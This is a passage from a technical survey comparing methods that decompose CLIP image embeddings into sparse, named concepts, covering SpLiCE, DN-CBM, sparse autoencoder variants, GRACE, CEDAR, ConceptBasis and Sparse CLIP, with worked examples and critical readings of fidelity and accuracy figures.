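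*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a different rule, which matches latents to words by their scores across a set of images. A latent's score for an image is how strongly it responds to that image, and a word's score is the similarity between the word's embedding and the image's embedding. Each latent gets the word whose pattern of scores is most like its own. This avoids comparing an atom directly with a text embedding, but the result depends on the chosen images, and CLIP still supplies the scores for the words.

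The naming step does not change the atoms or coefficients, so a user can replace the word list and rename all the latents without retraining the autoencoder. In SpLiCE, changing the word list changes the dictionary.

### Classifying from the latents

For each labeled dataset, Rao and colleagues train a linear probe on the coefficients and leave CLIP and the autoencoder unchanged. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the coefficients, so each latent's contribution is its coefficient times its weight for that class. One image has large coefficients for "colorful", "fence" and "spheres", and the probe classifies it as a ball pit. In two junkyard pictures, "corrosion" contributes most to both predictions, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other.

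The probe is trained to reduce its classification error plus λ₂ times the sum of its weights' absolute values. This second L1 penalty is meant to keep the number of concepts behind each class small. Rao and colleagues tried λ₂ values of 0, 0.1 and 1 and kept the probe with the best validation accuracy, but a value of 0 means no penalty, so this procedure doesn't ensure that the chosen probe is sparse. They also counted how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of a class's score, and found that a small loss of accuracy can make explanations much shorter.

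In their basic forms, SpLiCE and DN-CBM classify images differently. SpLiCE rebuilds an embedding from its coefficients and compares it with the class names, which requires no labeled images. DN-CBM trains a probe on the coefficients using labeled images for each new task, and the probe can find the best weight for each latent whether or not the latent's name is right. The probe's high accuracy is therefore evidence that the coefficients contain useful information, but not that the names are correct.

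### Later rules for choosing active latents

As in the tiger example, the L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients it doesn't set to zero, so the autoencoder understates how strongly a concept is present. Later designs, most of them from research on language models, limit the number of active latents directly.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest latent values for each input and sets the others to zero. This makes the L1 penalty unnecessary, and the user can choose the number of active latents instead of searching for a λ that produces it. TopK autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-4 more accurately than ReLU autoencoders did at the same sparsity.

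Dead latents are a bigger problem with TopK, because a latent that never ranks among the top k gets no training signal from the squared error. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They therefore initialized each latent's encoder vector to equal its atom, and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the active ones leave out. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on CLIP without reviving dead latents, and one with k = 64 ended up with 335 dead latents out of 6,144.

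TopK also uses the same number of latents for a plain picture of an apple as for one of a crowded street. BatchTopK, by Bussmann and colleagues, instead keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so inputs average k active latents but can differ widely. In tests on a language model, some inputs had one active latent and others had more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed the internal states of two language models more accurately than TopK did at the same average sparsity.

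After training, BatchTopK needs a different rule for choosing active latents, because otherwise an image's description would depend on the other images in its batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest value kept in each of several batches and average these values to get one threshold. A latent is then active if its value exceeds the threshold.

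Zaigrajew and colleagues designed their Matryoshka autoencoder for CLIP and named it after the nested Russian dolls. During training it applies TopK several times to the same image, with larger and larger k, and rebuilds the embedding each time. Its loss is

α₁‖z − ẑ₁‖² + α₂‖z − ẑ₂‖² + … + αₕ‖z − ẑₕ‖²

where ẑ₁ uses the fewest latents and ẑₕ the most. For a dictionary of 6,144 latents, k starts at 64 and doubles until it approaches the full number. The weights α are either all equal or larger for the reconstructions with fewer latents. The most active latents must therefore give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, and the others add detail.

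To see how TopK and BatchTopK differ, suppose an autoencoder has four latents. Before selection, their values are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 for a plain image and 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 for a crowded one. The two images form one batch, and k is 2 for both rules.

| Rule | Active in the plain image | Active in the crowded image | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | Squared error plus L1 penalty |
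| TopK | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7 | Squared error plus a term for dead latents |
| BatchTopK | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | Same as TopK |
| Matryoshka with k = 1, 2 and 4 | 0.9; then 0.9, 0.3; then 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8; then 0.8, 0.7; then all four | Weighted sum of the squared errors at each k |

Zaigrajew and colleagues say that their autoencoder learns a hierarchy, with broad concepts at low k and finer ones at higher k. Nesting alone can't show this, because the k most active latents are always included when k is increased, whatever they stand for. The researchers also rebuilt embeddings from a growing number of latents, starting with the most active. Reconstructions from TopK autoencoders stopped improving soon after the number of latents used in training, while those from Matryoshka autoencoders kept improving. This shows that the additional latents carry useful detail, but not that the first ones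 stand for broader concepts.

After training, a user can choose any k for a Matryoshka autoencoder or drop the limit and keep only ReLU. Without a limit, the descriptions are long. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' sparser Matryoshka version with 6,144 latents, 82.9% of latents are zero on ImageNet images. This leaves about 1,050 active latents per image, far more than the 10 to 30 concepts that Bhalla and colleagues recommend. Zaigrajew and colleagues report the share of zero latents as L0, a term that usually means the number of nonzero coefficients.

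Researchers still use the older rules on CLIP. *TEVI* (2026) edits image embeddings with a ReLU autoencoder that has a sparsity penalty, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses TopK.

### One pass or an optimization for each image

A trained autoencoder finds an image's coefficients in a single pass. The DN-CBM encoder with 8,192 latents performs about 8.4 million multiplications, one per weight, and then applies ReLU. SpLiCE instead solves an optimization problem for each image. Comparing one embedding with SpLiCE's 15,000 atoms, at 512 numbers each, takes 7.7 million multiplications, and the solver repeats calculations of at least this size for up to 1,000 rounds.

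Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, timed SpLiCE on an H100, a fast graphics processor. They did not time a sparse autoencoder, but their own method, EZPC, is a reasonable substitute because both compute concept scores with one matrix multiplication.

| Method | Time per image for the concept step | Time per image for the full pipeline |
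|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | – | 5.8 ms |
| EZPC | 0.0006 ms | 5.9 ms |
| SpLiCE | 4.5 ms | 338.5 ms |

Ozdemir and colleagues attribute SpLiCE's slowness to the optimization it runs for each image. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, since the concept step takes only 4.5 of the 338.5 milliseconds per image. For a million images, the concept step would take 75 minutes, less than CLIP itself needs, while the full pipeline would take nearly four days. The solver is slower than a single multiplication, but the 59-fold slowdown they report for the full pipeline may be due more to the software than to the method.

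The autoencoder is fast once trained, but training it takes a lot of compute. DN-CBM's training makes 200 passes over about three million images, and trying every combination of the settings that Rao and colleagues list would take 75 such runs. A Matryoshka autoencoder needs more compute because it decodes each embedding several times during training, although Zaigrajew and colleagues trained each of theirs on a single graphics processor. A new version of CLIP also needs a new autoencoder, while SpLiCE only has to embed its word list again and recompute two averages. SpLiCE therefore takes less compute for a few thousand images, and an autoencoder becomes more attractive for a large or growing collection.

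A single pass also can't always find the best coefficients. In the earlier example, "dog" is at (1, 0), "spots" is at (0, 1) and "dalmatian" is halfway between them. For an image at (x, y), with both numbers positive, the exact sum with the lowest total weight gives "dalmatian" a coefficient of 1.41 times the smaller of x and y. A latent can't compute this for every image, because it can only add fixed multiples of x and y, perhaps with a constant, and replace a negative result with zero. An autoencoder must therefore accept some error or learn atoms that suit its simple encoder, which may not be the atoms that describe the embeddings best.

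The speed comes from the encoder, not from learning the atoms. As a comparison for SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues learned dictionaries from image embeddings but found the coefficients by optimization. In principle, someone could also train an encoder to predict coefficients for a fixed list of words. The choice between words and learned atoms is therefore separate from the choice between a solver and an encoder, even though SpLiCE and DN-CBM differ in both.

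## The case for changing the embedding or the objective

SpLiCE and DN-CBM both use CLIP's embeddings unchanged and judge reconstructions by squared error. Several methods from 2026 change the embeddings, the objective, or both. Most are designed to provide named concepts from the start, as SpLiCE does, but are based on the view that reconstructing every image embedding from raw word vectors is the wrong problem.

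Besides the modality gap, Peirone and colleagues object that SpLiCE optimizes each image's description separately, so nothing encourages it to describe similar images similarly. Their method, GRACE, instead learns one set of rules from many images.

### Raw word vectors as a basis

Experiments with EZPC, the fast scoring method of Ozdemir and colleagues, show how badly raw word vectors can perform. EZPC has one direction a for each concept and scores a class embedding t for an image embedding z as

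(z · a₁)(t · a₁) + (z · a₂)(t · a₂) + …

A concept adds to the score if both the image and the class have it. Accuracy on images from 80 ImageNet classes was 1.3% when the plain embeddings of the concept names were used as directions, compared with 68.0% for CLIP. Training the directions raised the accuracy from 1.3% to 67.4%.

The likely cause is that the word embeddings are so similar to each other. Pairs of concepts in this test had an average cosine of 0.69, so all the directions share a large common component, and the sum includes it thousands of times. The class with the most of this component then scores highest for every image. Always choosing the same one of the 80 classes would give 1.25% accuracy on those classes and 0% on the other 20, which is almost exactly what Ozdemir and colleagues measured. SpLiCE avoids the problem by centering the embeddings and fitting its coefficients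 jointly. It reached 37.1% in the same test without any training, so the failure of the raw vectors here doesn't show that they are useless for decomposition.

EZPC is trained to make its concept scores reproduce CLIP's similarities while keeping each direction close to its word. The trained directions had an average cosine of 0.65 with their own words' embeddings, and Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that the directions kept their meanings. But two different words had an average cosine of 0.69 before training, so a trained direction is, on average, less similar to its own word than one word was to another. High accuracy doesn't show that the directions kept their meanings either. When the researchers removed the part of the training that holds directions near their words, accuracy rose to 68.0%, the same as CLIP's, but they found the explanations harder to interpret.

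### GRACE: preserving similarities among images

GRACE begins by computing the cosine similarity between an image embedding and every word embedding. Synonyms all get similar scores, so a small neural network, the gate, takes the image embedding as input and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each word. GRACE multiplies each word's similarity by this number, and a softmax function turns the results into positive weights w that sum to one. The rebuilt embedding is

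ẑ = Q(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

where c₁ to cₙ are the word embeddings and Q is a rotation. The rotation moves all the words together toward the region of the image embeddings and leaves the angles between words unchanged. Training fits only the gate and Q.

With every vector rescaled to length one, the main part of the loss for a batch of images is

−Σᵢ log [ exp(ẑᵢ · zᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(ẑᵢ · zₖ / τ) ] + Σᵢ Σₖ (ẑᵢ · ẑₖ − zᵢ · zₖ)²

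The first term rewards a rebuilt embedding for being more similar to its own original than to the other images. The second penalizes any difference between the similarities among the rebuilt embeddings and those among the originals. Neither term requires ẑ to equal z. If every rebuilt embedding differed from its original by the same rotation, the second term would be zero, however large the squared error. For the same reason, the rotation Q has no effect on the second term, so only the first determines which rotation GRACE learns.

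Two other terms favor concentrated weights and similar weights for images of the same category. GRACE therefore needs category labels, such as ImageNet's classes, but not concept labels. Its weights are only loosely sparse, since softmax never produces an exact zero. In a test with 2,139 words, the 50 largest weights made up 73% of the total. The gate reduces repetition. When Peirone and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 120 clusters of related words, the top 25 words for an ImageNet class typically came from 16 clusters with the gate and 9 without it.

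Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on ImageNet and compared it with SpLiCE on faithfulness, a measure of how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve CLIP's own predictions:

| Test images | SpLiCE | GRACE, words from ImageNet captions | GRACE, words from LAION captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.3 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| Flowers | 26.1 | 41.8 | 31.9 |
| Food | 51.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 |

SpLiCE's words come from LAION, so the last column gives the fairer comparison. GRACE is still ahead, but on flowers most of its lead came from the word list. GRACE also loses much of CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, CLIP classified 61.9% of images correctly, GRACE 48.0% and SpLiCE 42.9%.

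GRACE's particular objective may not be responsible for the improvement. An earlier method, EXPLAIN-R, from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model*, also trains a substitute representation made of concepts to reproduce CLIP's similarities. It takes the concepts from automatically generated captions. When Peirone and colleagues replaced those concepts with the words closest to each image in CLIP's own space, EXPLAIN-R beat GRACE on ImageNet, with 52.5% accuracy and a faithfulness of 67.7, though GRACE did better on flowers and food.

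Other tests used videos and Perception Encoder, a newer image-text model. People had rated how similar pairs of videos were in action, subjects, objects, location and order of events. Similarities computed from GRACE's weights had an average correlation of 0.56 with these ratings, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights. GRACE's advantage was largest for subjects and location, while SpLiCE did better on objects. SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings also scored higher when compared with the videos' captions, at 0.45 against 0.42 for GRACE's. GRACE's descriptions may therefore be closer than SpLiCE's to human judgment even where its reconstructions are not.

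The most informative experiment varied how freely training could move the words, using a smaller vocabulary of 700:

| Treatment of the word embeddings | Faithfulness in matching videos to text | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 67.1 | 0.54 |
| Rotation, as in GRACE | 77.9 | 0.51 |
| Any linear map | 79.9 | 0.48 |
| Small neural network | 80.4 | 0.48 |

SpLiCE's faithfulness on the same task was 70.4. GRACE scored lower when the words were left in place, so its advantage depended on moving the words as well as on the new objective. But the more freedom training had to move them, the less the weights agreed with people. The rotation is a compromise between faithfulness and meaning.

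### CEDAR: rotating the embedding space

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) rotate the image embeddings themselves in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*. Their method, CEDAR, subtracts the average embedding, rotates the result, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. It then reverses the rotation and adds the average back. Training adjusts the rotation to minimize the error caused by zeroing those coordinates.

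A two-dimensional example shows why a rotation can help. Suppose some embeddings lie at (0.71, 0.71) and the others at (0.71, −0.71). Describing each embedding takes two coordinates, but only one after a 45-degree rotation. Principal component analysis also rotates the data, but it keeps the same k coordinates for every image, whereas CEDAR can keep different ones for each image.

For a CLIP model with embeddings of 768 numbers, CEDAR has 768 atoms, all perpendicular to one another. Training starts by keeping all the coordinates, gradually lowers the number kept, k, to 10, and then varies k at random between 1 and 19. CEDAR names its axes the same way DN-CBM names its latents, so it has the same difficulty with names. It also keeps large negative coordinates, although an axis's name describes only its positive end.

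Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with four sparse autoencoders of 6,144 latents each. They adjusted a threshold for each method until it left the same share of the embeddings' variance unexplained, then counted the active coordinates or latents per image:

| Method | Active per image at 25% unexplained | Active per image at 35% unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| BatchTopK | 4.2 | 1.6 |
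| TopK | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Matryoshka | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| ReLU | 27.3 | 6.8 |

The CEDAR paper interprets its results as support for the idea that CLIP's embeddings look tangled mainly because of the choice of axes, not because they have too few dimensions for their concepts. If so, overcomplete dictionaries would be unnecessary. CEDAR comes surprisingly close to BatchTopK with an eighth as many atoms, but BatchTopK needed fewer active latents at every error level. BatchTopK also did better on a measure that accounts for dictionary size by counting the possible sets of active atoms. It did so even though the test favored CEDAR, which was trained for about 10 active coordinates, while the TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders were trained for 64 and 32. The extra atoms therefore seem to be useful.

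The evidence that CEDAR's descriptions are more readable comes from small studies. In one, 23 people compared word lists for eight images and tended to prefer CEDAR's to those of a Matryoshka autoencoder. In another, 22 people more often picked CEDAR's words as relevant. Both studies used embeddings from CoCa, another image-text model. A third study, with 21 people, tested captions that a text decoder wrote from sparse embeddings. Cutting coordinates without the rotation mostly gave captions that didn't fit the image, while captions made with CEDAR got ratings close to those for captions made from the full embeddings.

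### ConceptBasis: separating concepts that occur together

A rotation preserves every angle, so it can't separate concepts whose directions already overlap. Zhou and Gerych (2026) make this criticism of CEDAR in *ConceptBasis*, and it applies equally to the rotation in GRACE. They say directions may overlap because the concepts occur together in the data, which distorts estimates of their directions, or because the model really represents them with similar directions.

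A common way to find the direction for "red" is to take the average embedding of images with red things and subtract the average embedding of images without them. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to an embedding for "red" and (0, 1) for "round". Half the images are red and half are round, but 80% of red images are round, compared with 20% of the others. The difference between averages for "red" is then (1, 0.6), because red images are also more often round. For "round" it is (0.6, 1). These estimates have a cosine of 0.88, although the true directions are perpendicular.

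Joint regression removes this distortion by estimating all the concepts' effects at once. Let the rows of Z be the image embeddings and let the columns of Y record, with 1 or 0, which concepts each image has, with averages subtracted from both. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps the estimates from becoming too large, gives

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n

where n is the number of images, I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the restraint. Each row of B is a partial effect, the change in the embedding that goes with one concept while the others stay the same. In the example, with α near zero, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The method can correct only for concepts in its dictionary.

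ConceptBasis then changes the embeddings to reduce the remaining overlap. It starts from SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, and leaves its encoders unchanged. Two small neural networks, called adapters, turn the encoders' image and text embeddings into new ones of 256 numbers. The adapters learn to match images with captions. Once per pass through the data, they also learn to make the directions of 256 concepts closer to perpendicular. Gemma 4, a language model that accepts images, proposed the concepts. Zhou and Gerych merged synonyms, and Gemma then labeled each image for every concept.

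To test whether concepts can be combined by addition, Zhou and Gerych chose ten attributes of an image, summed each candidate image's scores for them, and checked whether the original image was among the five with the highest totals. Recall@5 is the share of trials in which it was. The 278 candidates all showed kinds of object absent from the adapters' training data. Overlap is the root mean square of the cosines between concept directions.

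| Training of the adapters | Directions used in the test | Overlap | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | Differences between averages | 0.171 | 0.572 |
| Captions only | Partial effects | 0.111 | 0.575 |
| Captions only | Partial effects, made exactly perpendicular afterward | 0 | 0.657 |
| Captions, plus separation of differences between averages | Differences between averages | 0.124 | 0.620 |
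| ConceptBasis: captions, plus separation of partial effects | Partial effects | 0.057 | 0.728 |
| Captions, plus practice at the ten-attribute task | Partial effects | 0.104 | 0.822 |

ConceptBasis lowers overlap from 0.124 to 0.057 and raises Recall@5 from 0.620 to 0.728, compared with the same kind of training on differences between averages. Random directions in 256 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.063. Ordinary matching of images and captions hardly changes.

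Better estimates of the directions barely improved retrieval when the embeddings stayed the same. Making the directions exactly perpendicular afterward gave about half of the total gain, and the rest required new embeddings. Training directly on the task worked better still and left nearly twice as much overlap, so low overlap isn't the only way to make concepts combine by addition. Gemma supplied the attributes for both training and testing, so some of the success may reflect the way it labels images. Zhou and Gerych also found that SpLiCE often gives a zero coefficient to a word that describes the image, which is partly why they wanted concepts that can't substitute for one another.

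### Sparse CLIP: training for sparsity from the start

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train a new model whose embeddings are already sparse. They change CLIP in two ways, widening its output from 768 numbers to 55,296 and passing it through a ReLU function. The training objective is still to match images with their captions.

These changes produce sparsity because nonnegative numbers can't cancel out. In an ordinary embedding, positive and negative products can add up to a similarity of zero. If all the numbers are zero or positive, the similarity is zero only when the two embeddings have no active unit in common. Pushing mismatched images and captions apart therefore favors units that are active for few inputs. In small trials, ReLU reduced accuracy when the output wasn't also widened, but it worked better than the L1 penalty or TopK during training.

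Qin and colleagues then trained two large versions on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs and compared them with a dense model:

| Model | Average accuracy on six general image tests | ImageNet accuracy | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 75.1% | 78.0% | 62.7% |
| Sparse | 75.6% | 77.1% | 59.9% |
| Sparser | 75.1% | 77.0% | 57.0% |

Sparsity reduced classification accuracy little or not at all, but it made caption retrieval worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly encode the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several subjects. The wider output also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the extra parameters helped accuracy.

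Qin and colleagues argue that training a model to be sparse from the start works better than adding an autoencoder afterward. One such autoencoder, from the Prisma project, reduced the average accuracy of the CLIP model it was added to from 57.5% to 56.6%. Qin and colleagues also measured clarity, the average similarity among the images that activate a unit. On ImageNet, clarity was 0.559 for their sparser model and about 0.52 for two existing autoencoders, compared with 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. About 86% of the sparser model's units were active for at least two images, compared with 41 to 45% of the autoencoders' units.

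This comparison isn't well controlled. Prisma's autoencoder was built for a smaller CLIP model and trained only on ImageNet images. Its latents also respond to more images on average, which tends to lower clarity. A fairer test would add an autoencoder to the dense model in the table and match the autoencoder's sparsity to Sparse CLIP's. The sparser model still has 344 active units for an average ImageNet image, too many for a short description.

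Sparse CLIP has a clearer advantage in naming its units. Most of them respond to both images and text, so Qin and colleagues can run a word through the text encoder and see which units it activates. One unit, for example, responds to the names of British cities and to pictures of British money, buildings and food. Earlier researchers trained autoencoders on both image and text embeddings from CLIP and found that most latents responded to only one of the two.

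### What carries over to the original CLIP

CEDAR's results apply most directly to the original CLIP because the rotation it applies is reversible and adds no information, so any structure in the new coordinates was already in the embeddings. But the cut discards a good deal of information, and the coordinates least affected by it aren't necessarily the ones people would call concepts.

GRACE's results are harder to interpret. Its word similarities come from CLIP, but its gate is a neural network that can use anything in the embedding. The gate could give "kitchen" a large weight because it has learned which images go with that word, even if CLIP's vector for "kitchen" isn't part of the embedding. Shuffling the word embeddings before training could test this. If GRACE preserved the images' similarities equally well with the wrong words, its faithfulness would be little evidence that the weights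 reflect the words' meanings. Peirone and colleagues believe that GRACE exposes structure already in the model, but they concede that they haven't shown a causal link between its concepts and the model's behavior.

ConceptBasis's success partly counts against the idea that ordinary embeddings already consist of separable, named parts. If they did, better estimates of the directions should have been enough. All the visual information came from the unchanged SigLIP 2 encoder, so its embeddings must contain the concepts in some form. But the adapters had to rearrange them before simple sums worked well.

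Researchers who learn their dictionaries have also begun to change the embeddings before training them. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on DN-CBM, divide the image into patches and smooth CLIP's patch embeddings, using another vision model, DINO, to decide which patches belong together. They then train a Matryoshka autoencoder and name its latents. These latents were more consistent and easier to locate in the image than those of earlier methods, but some of this improvement may come from DINO.

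Qin and colleagues note that what they learn from their Sparse CLIP models doesn't transfer directly to existing dense ones. A developer who is free to choose an image encoder could use Sparse CLIP and read its units. But explaining why an existing search engine or image generator treats a picture as it does requires a description of the CLIP model inside that system.

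## How much of the embedding each method keeps

Every method's sparse sum leaves out part of the embedding, whatever dictionary it uses. Researchers measure this loss in several ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Bhalla and colleagues mostly report accuracy and cosine similarity for SpLiCE, while people who train autoencoders usually report explained variance, so the published figures can rarely be compared directly.

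### Measures of fidelity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the original embedding z and the rebuilt embedding ẑ. Explained variance, or R², compares the squared error with how much the embeddings vary around their average μ:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − ẑᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μ‖²

R² is 0 if the method returns the mean embedding μ for every image, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Many papers instead report the unexplained share, 1 − R². Task accuracy after reconstruction is the share of correct answers when the reconstruction ẑ replaces the original embedding z, for example in zero-shot classification. Faithfulness, as in the GRACE experiments, compares predictions from ẑ with CLIP's original predictions instead of the correct labels.

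An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose centered embeddings have only two coordinates. The first is 0.9 for daytime pictures and −0.9 for night pictures. The second is 0.44 for dogs and −0.44 for cats. All four combinations are equally common.

| What the sum keeps | Cosine | Explained variance | Accuracy at telling dogs from cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day or night | 0.90 | 81% | 50% |
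| Dog or cat | 0.44 | 19% | 100% |

Cosine and explained variance can also disagree, because only explained variance depends on length. Halving the length of a perfect reconstruction leaves its cosine at 1 but lowers its explained variance to 75%. The two measures disagree in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which used autoencoders with about 30 active latents to rebuild token vectors (which represent parts of an image inside the encoder) rather than the final embedding. For a version of CLIP, the autoencoders left 9.9% of the variance unexplained, with an average cosine of 0.923. For DINOv2, another vision model, they left only 3.9% unexplained, but the average cosine was lower, at 0.911. A few unusually long vectors, which the autoencoder rebuilt almost perfectly, probably account for much of DINOv2's variance.

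Rebuilt embeddings can be nearly as accurate as the originals even when many individual predictions differ. Peirone and colleagues tested SpLiCE on videos labeled with 157 actions, using Perception Encoder instead of CLIP. The rebuilt embeddings scored 26.9 on action recognition, not far below the original embeddings' 31.3. But their faithfulness was only 29.7 out of 100, so many individual predictions must have changed.

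### The score of an empty decomposition

SpLiCE adds the average image embedding back at the end, and this alone produces a fairly high cosine. For two images picked at random, the average dot product equals μ · μ, the squared length of the average embedding. Bhalla and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.3 between MSCOCO images, so μ has a length of about √0.3, or 0.55. An empty decomposition, with no words at all, returns μ rescaled to length one. Its average cosine with the original embeddings is

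average of z · μ/‖μ‖ = ‖μ‖² / ‖μ‖ = ‖μ‖ ≈ 0.55

Using the average embedding as the reconstruction for every image explains none of the variance and puts every image in the same class, but it still has a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the original embeddings. The SpLiCE paper compares CLIP's embeddings with reconstructions that include the average, so its cosines should be judged against this baseline, not zero. The exact baseline varies with the CLIP model and the images.

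A cosine measured before the average embedding μ is added back can be converted into one measured afterward. Let c be the cosine between the centered embedding and the sum of words. If both vectors are perpendicular to μ and the image embedding lies at the typical distance of 0.84 from μ, the cosine after adding μ back is (0.3 + 0.84c) / √1.3.

| Cosine before adding the average | Cosine after adding it |
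|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 |

A completely wrong set of words scores 0.26, lower than the roughly 0.55 for no words, because SpLiCE scales the sum of the word vectors to length one before adding the average embedding. The sum needs a cosine of about 0.39 with the centered embedding to match the score for no words. Bhalla and colleagues describe the scaling in their text but omit it from their formula for the rebuilt embedding. Without it, a sum of small length would stay near the average and score close to 0.55 even if the words were wrong.

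### Words, random atoms and learned atoms

Bhalla and colleagues compared their word list with two other kinds of dictionary, all with 15,000 atoms. One kind consisted of random directions. For the other, they used the FISTA algorithm to learn atoms that suit SpLiCE's objective, with separate dictionaries for MSCOCO images and captions. The word list gave clearly better zero-shot accuracy than either alternative, but it often did no better than random directions on cosine similarity. Results were similar for an older OpenAI CLIP model with 10,000 single words.

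Random atoms reach a surprisingly high cosine because there are so many to choose from. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 15,000 random directions has a cosine of roughly 0.18 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 3% of its squared length. After ten such steps, about 74% of the squared length remains. The sum of the ten components then has a cosine of about 0.5 with the centered embedding, or 0.64 after the average is added back.

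The word list has an advantage in zero-shot accuracy because SpLiCE rebuilds the image embedding from text embeddings, and zero-shot classification compares the rebuilt embedding with text embeddings. Choosing the word "dog", for example, directly raises the score of "A photo of a dog". The higher accuracy shows that SpLiCE tends to choose words related to the right class, but not that it keeps more of the embedding.

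With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy on four further datasets fell by between zero and nine percentage points:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

Bhalla and colleagues call this drop minor, which is fair for SUN397 and STL10, but the error rate on VOC 2007 more than doubled, from 8% to 17%.

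Later tests found larger losses, including the drop of 19 percentage points on ImageNet in the GRACE experiments. Peirone and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which a program has to find the caption that belongs to an image, or the reverse. The table shows how often the correct match came first:

| Task | CLIP | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, image to caption | 67.2% | 36.4% | 48.5% |
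| Flickr30k, caption to image | 63.6% | 36.8% | 42.8% |
| MSCOCO, image to caption | 51.9% | 32.3% | 41.8% |
| MSCOCO, caption to image | 47.5% | 29.9% | 33.6% |

SpLiCE ranked the correct match in the top ten 73 to 76% of the time, compared with 87 to 94% for CLIP. Its rebuilt embeddings usually keep the general subject of a picture but lose details that distinguish it from similar pictures. In Bhalla and colleagues' own retrieval tests, the word list did better than the other dictionaries when descriptions were short. With more than 30 atoms per image, the dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding the image for a caption.

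### Probes and the limit of 512 words

Bhalla and colleagues also tested linear probes. They trained one kind on CLIP's embeddings and applied it to SpLiCE's, and trained another kind directly on SpLiCE's:

| Dataset and words per image | Probe trained on CLIP | Probe trained on SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, 3 words | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR100, 23 words | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR100, 117 words | 0.97 | 0.95 |
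| MIT States, 4 words | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| MIT States, 27 words | 0.884 | 0.882 |

The original embeddings scored 0.97 on CIFAR100 and 0.883 on MIT States. These high scores are weak evidence of fidelity, because three words do almost as well as 117 on the test. The CIFAR100 figures are also hard to reconcile with the 83.1% that Rao and colleagues report for an ordinary linear probe on a CLIP model that divides images into smaller patches, so Bhalla and colleagues may have calculated accuracy differently.

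As the number of words grows, SpLiCE's zero-shot accuracy catches up with CLIP's. With 512 words per image, as many as the embedding has numbers, the results were:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE with 512 words |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| MIT States | 46.9% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | 55.2% | 55.2% |

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE completely recovers CLIP's accuracy at this limit. The rebuilt embeddings still differ from the originals, though, because they score higher than CLIP on CIFAR100, and exact copies would score the same.

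Recovery at this limit is also weak evidence that the words are meaningful, because random atoms could achieve it too. In two dimensions, three vectors 120 degrees apart can reach any point with nonnegative weights, using at most two vectors at a time. In 512 dimensions, nonnegative combinations of the atoms likewise reach every vector unless all the atoms lie on one side of some flat boundary through the origin. The chance of that is practically zero for 15,000 random atoms. Carathéodory's theorem then guarantees that no vector needs more than 512 of them. A dictionary of meaningless directions could therefore reproduce every embedding exactly, along with all of CLIP's predictions. Accuracy is more informative at 10 to 30 words, where the choice of atoms matters.

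### Learned dictionaries

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of learned dictionaries in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They tested five methods on CLIP, two versions of the related model SigLIP, and AIMv2, which is trained differently. They used 600,000 embeddings from MSCOCO and plotted R² against the number of active atoms. On all four models, sparse autoencoders explained more variance at the same sparsity than Semi-NMF, an older method that learns atoms and nonnegative coefficients. BatchTopK was slightly better than the other autoencoders.

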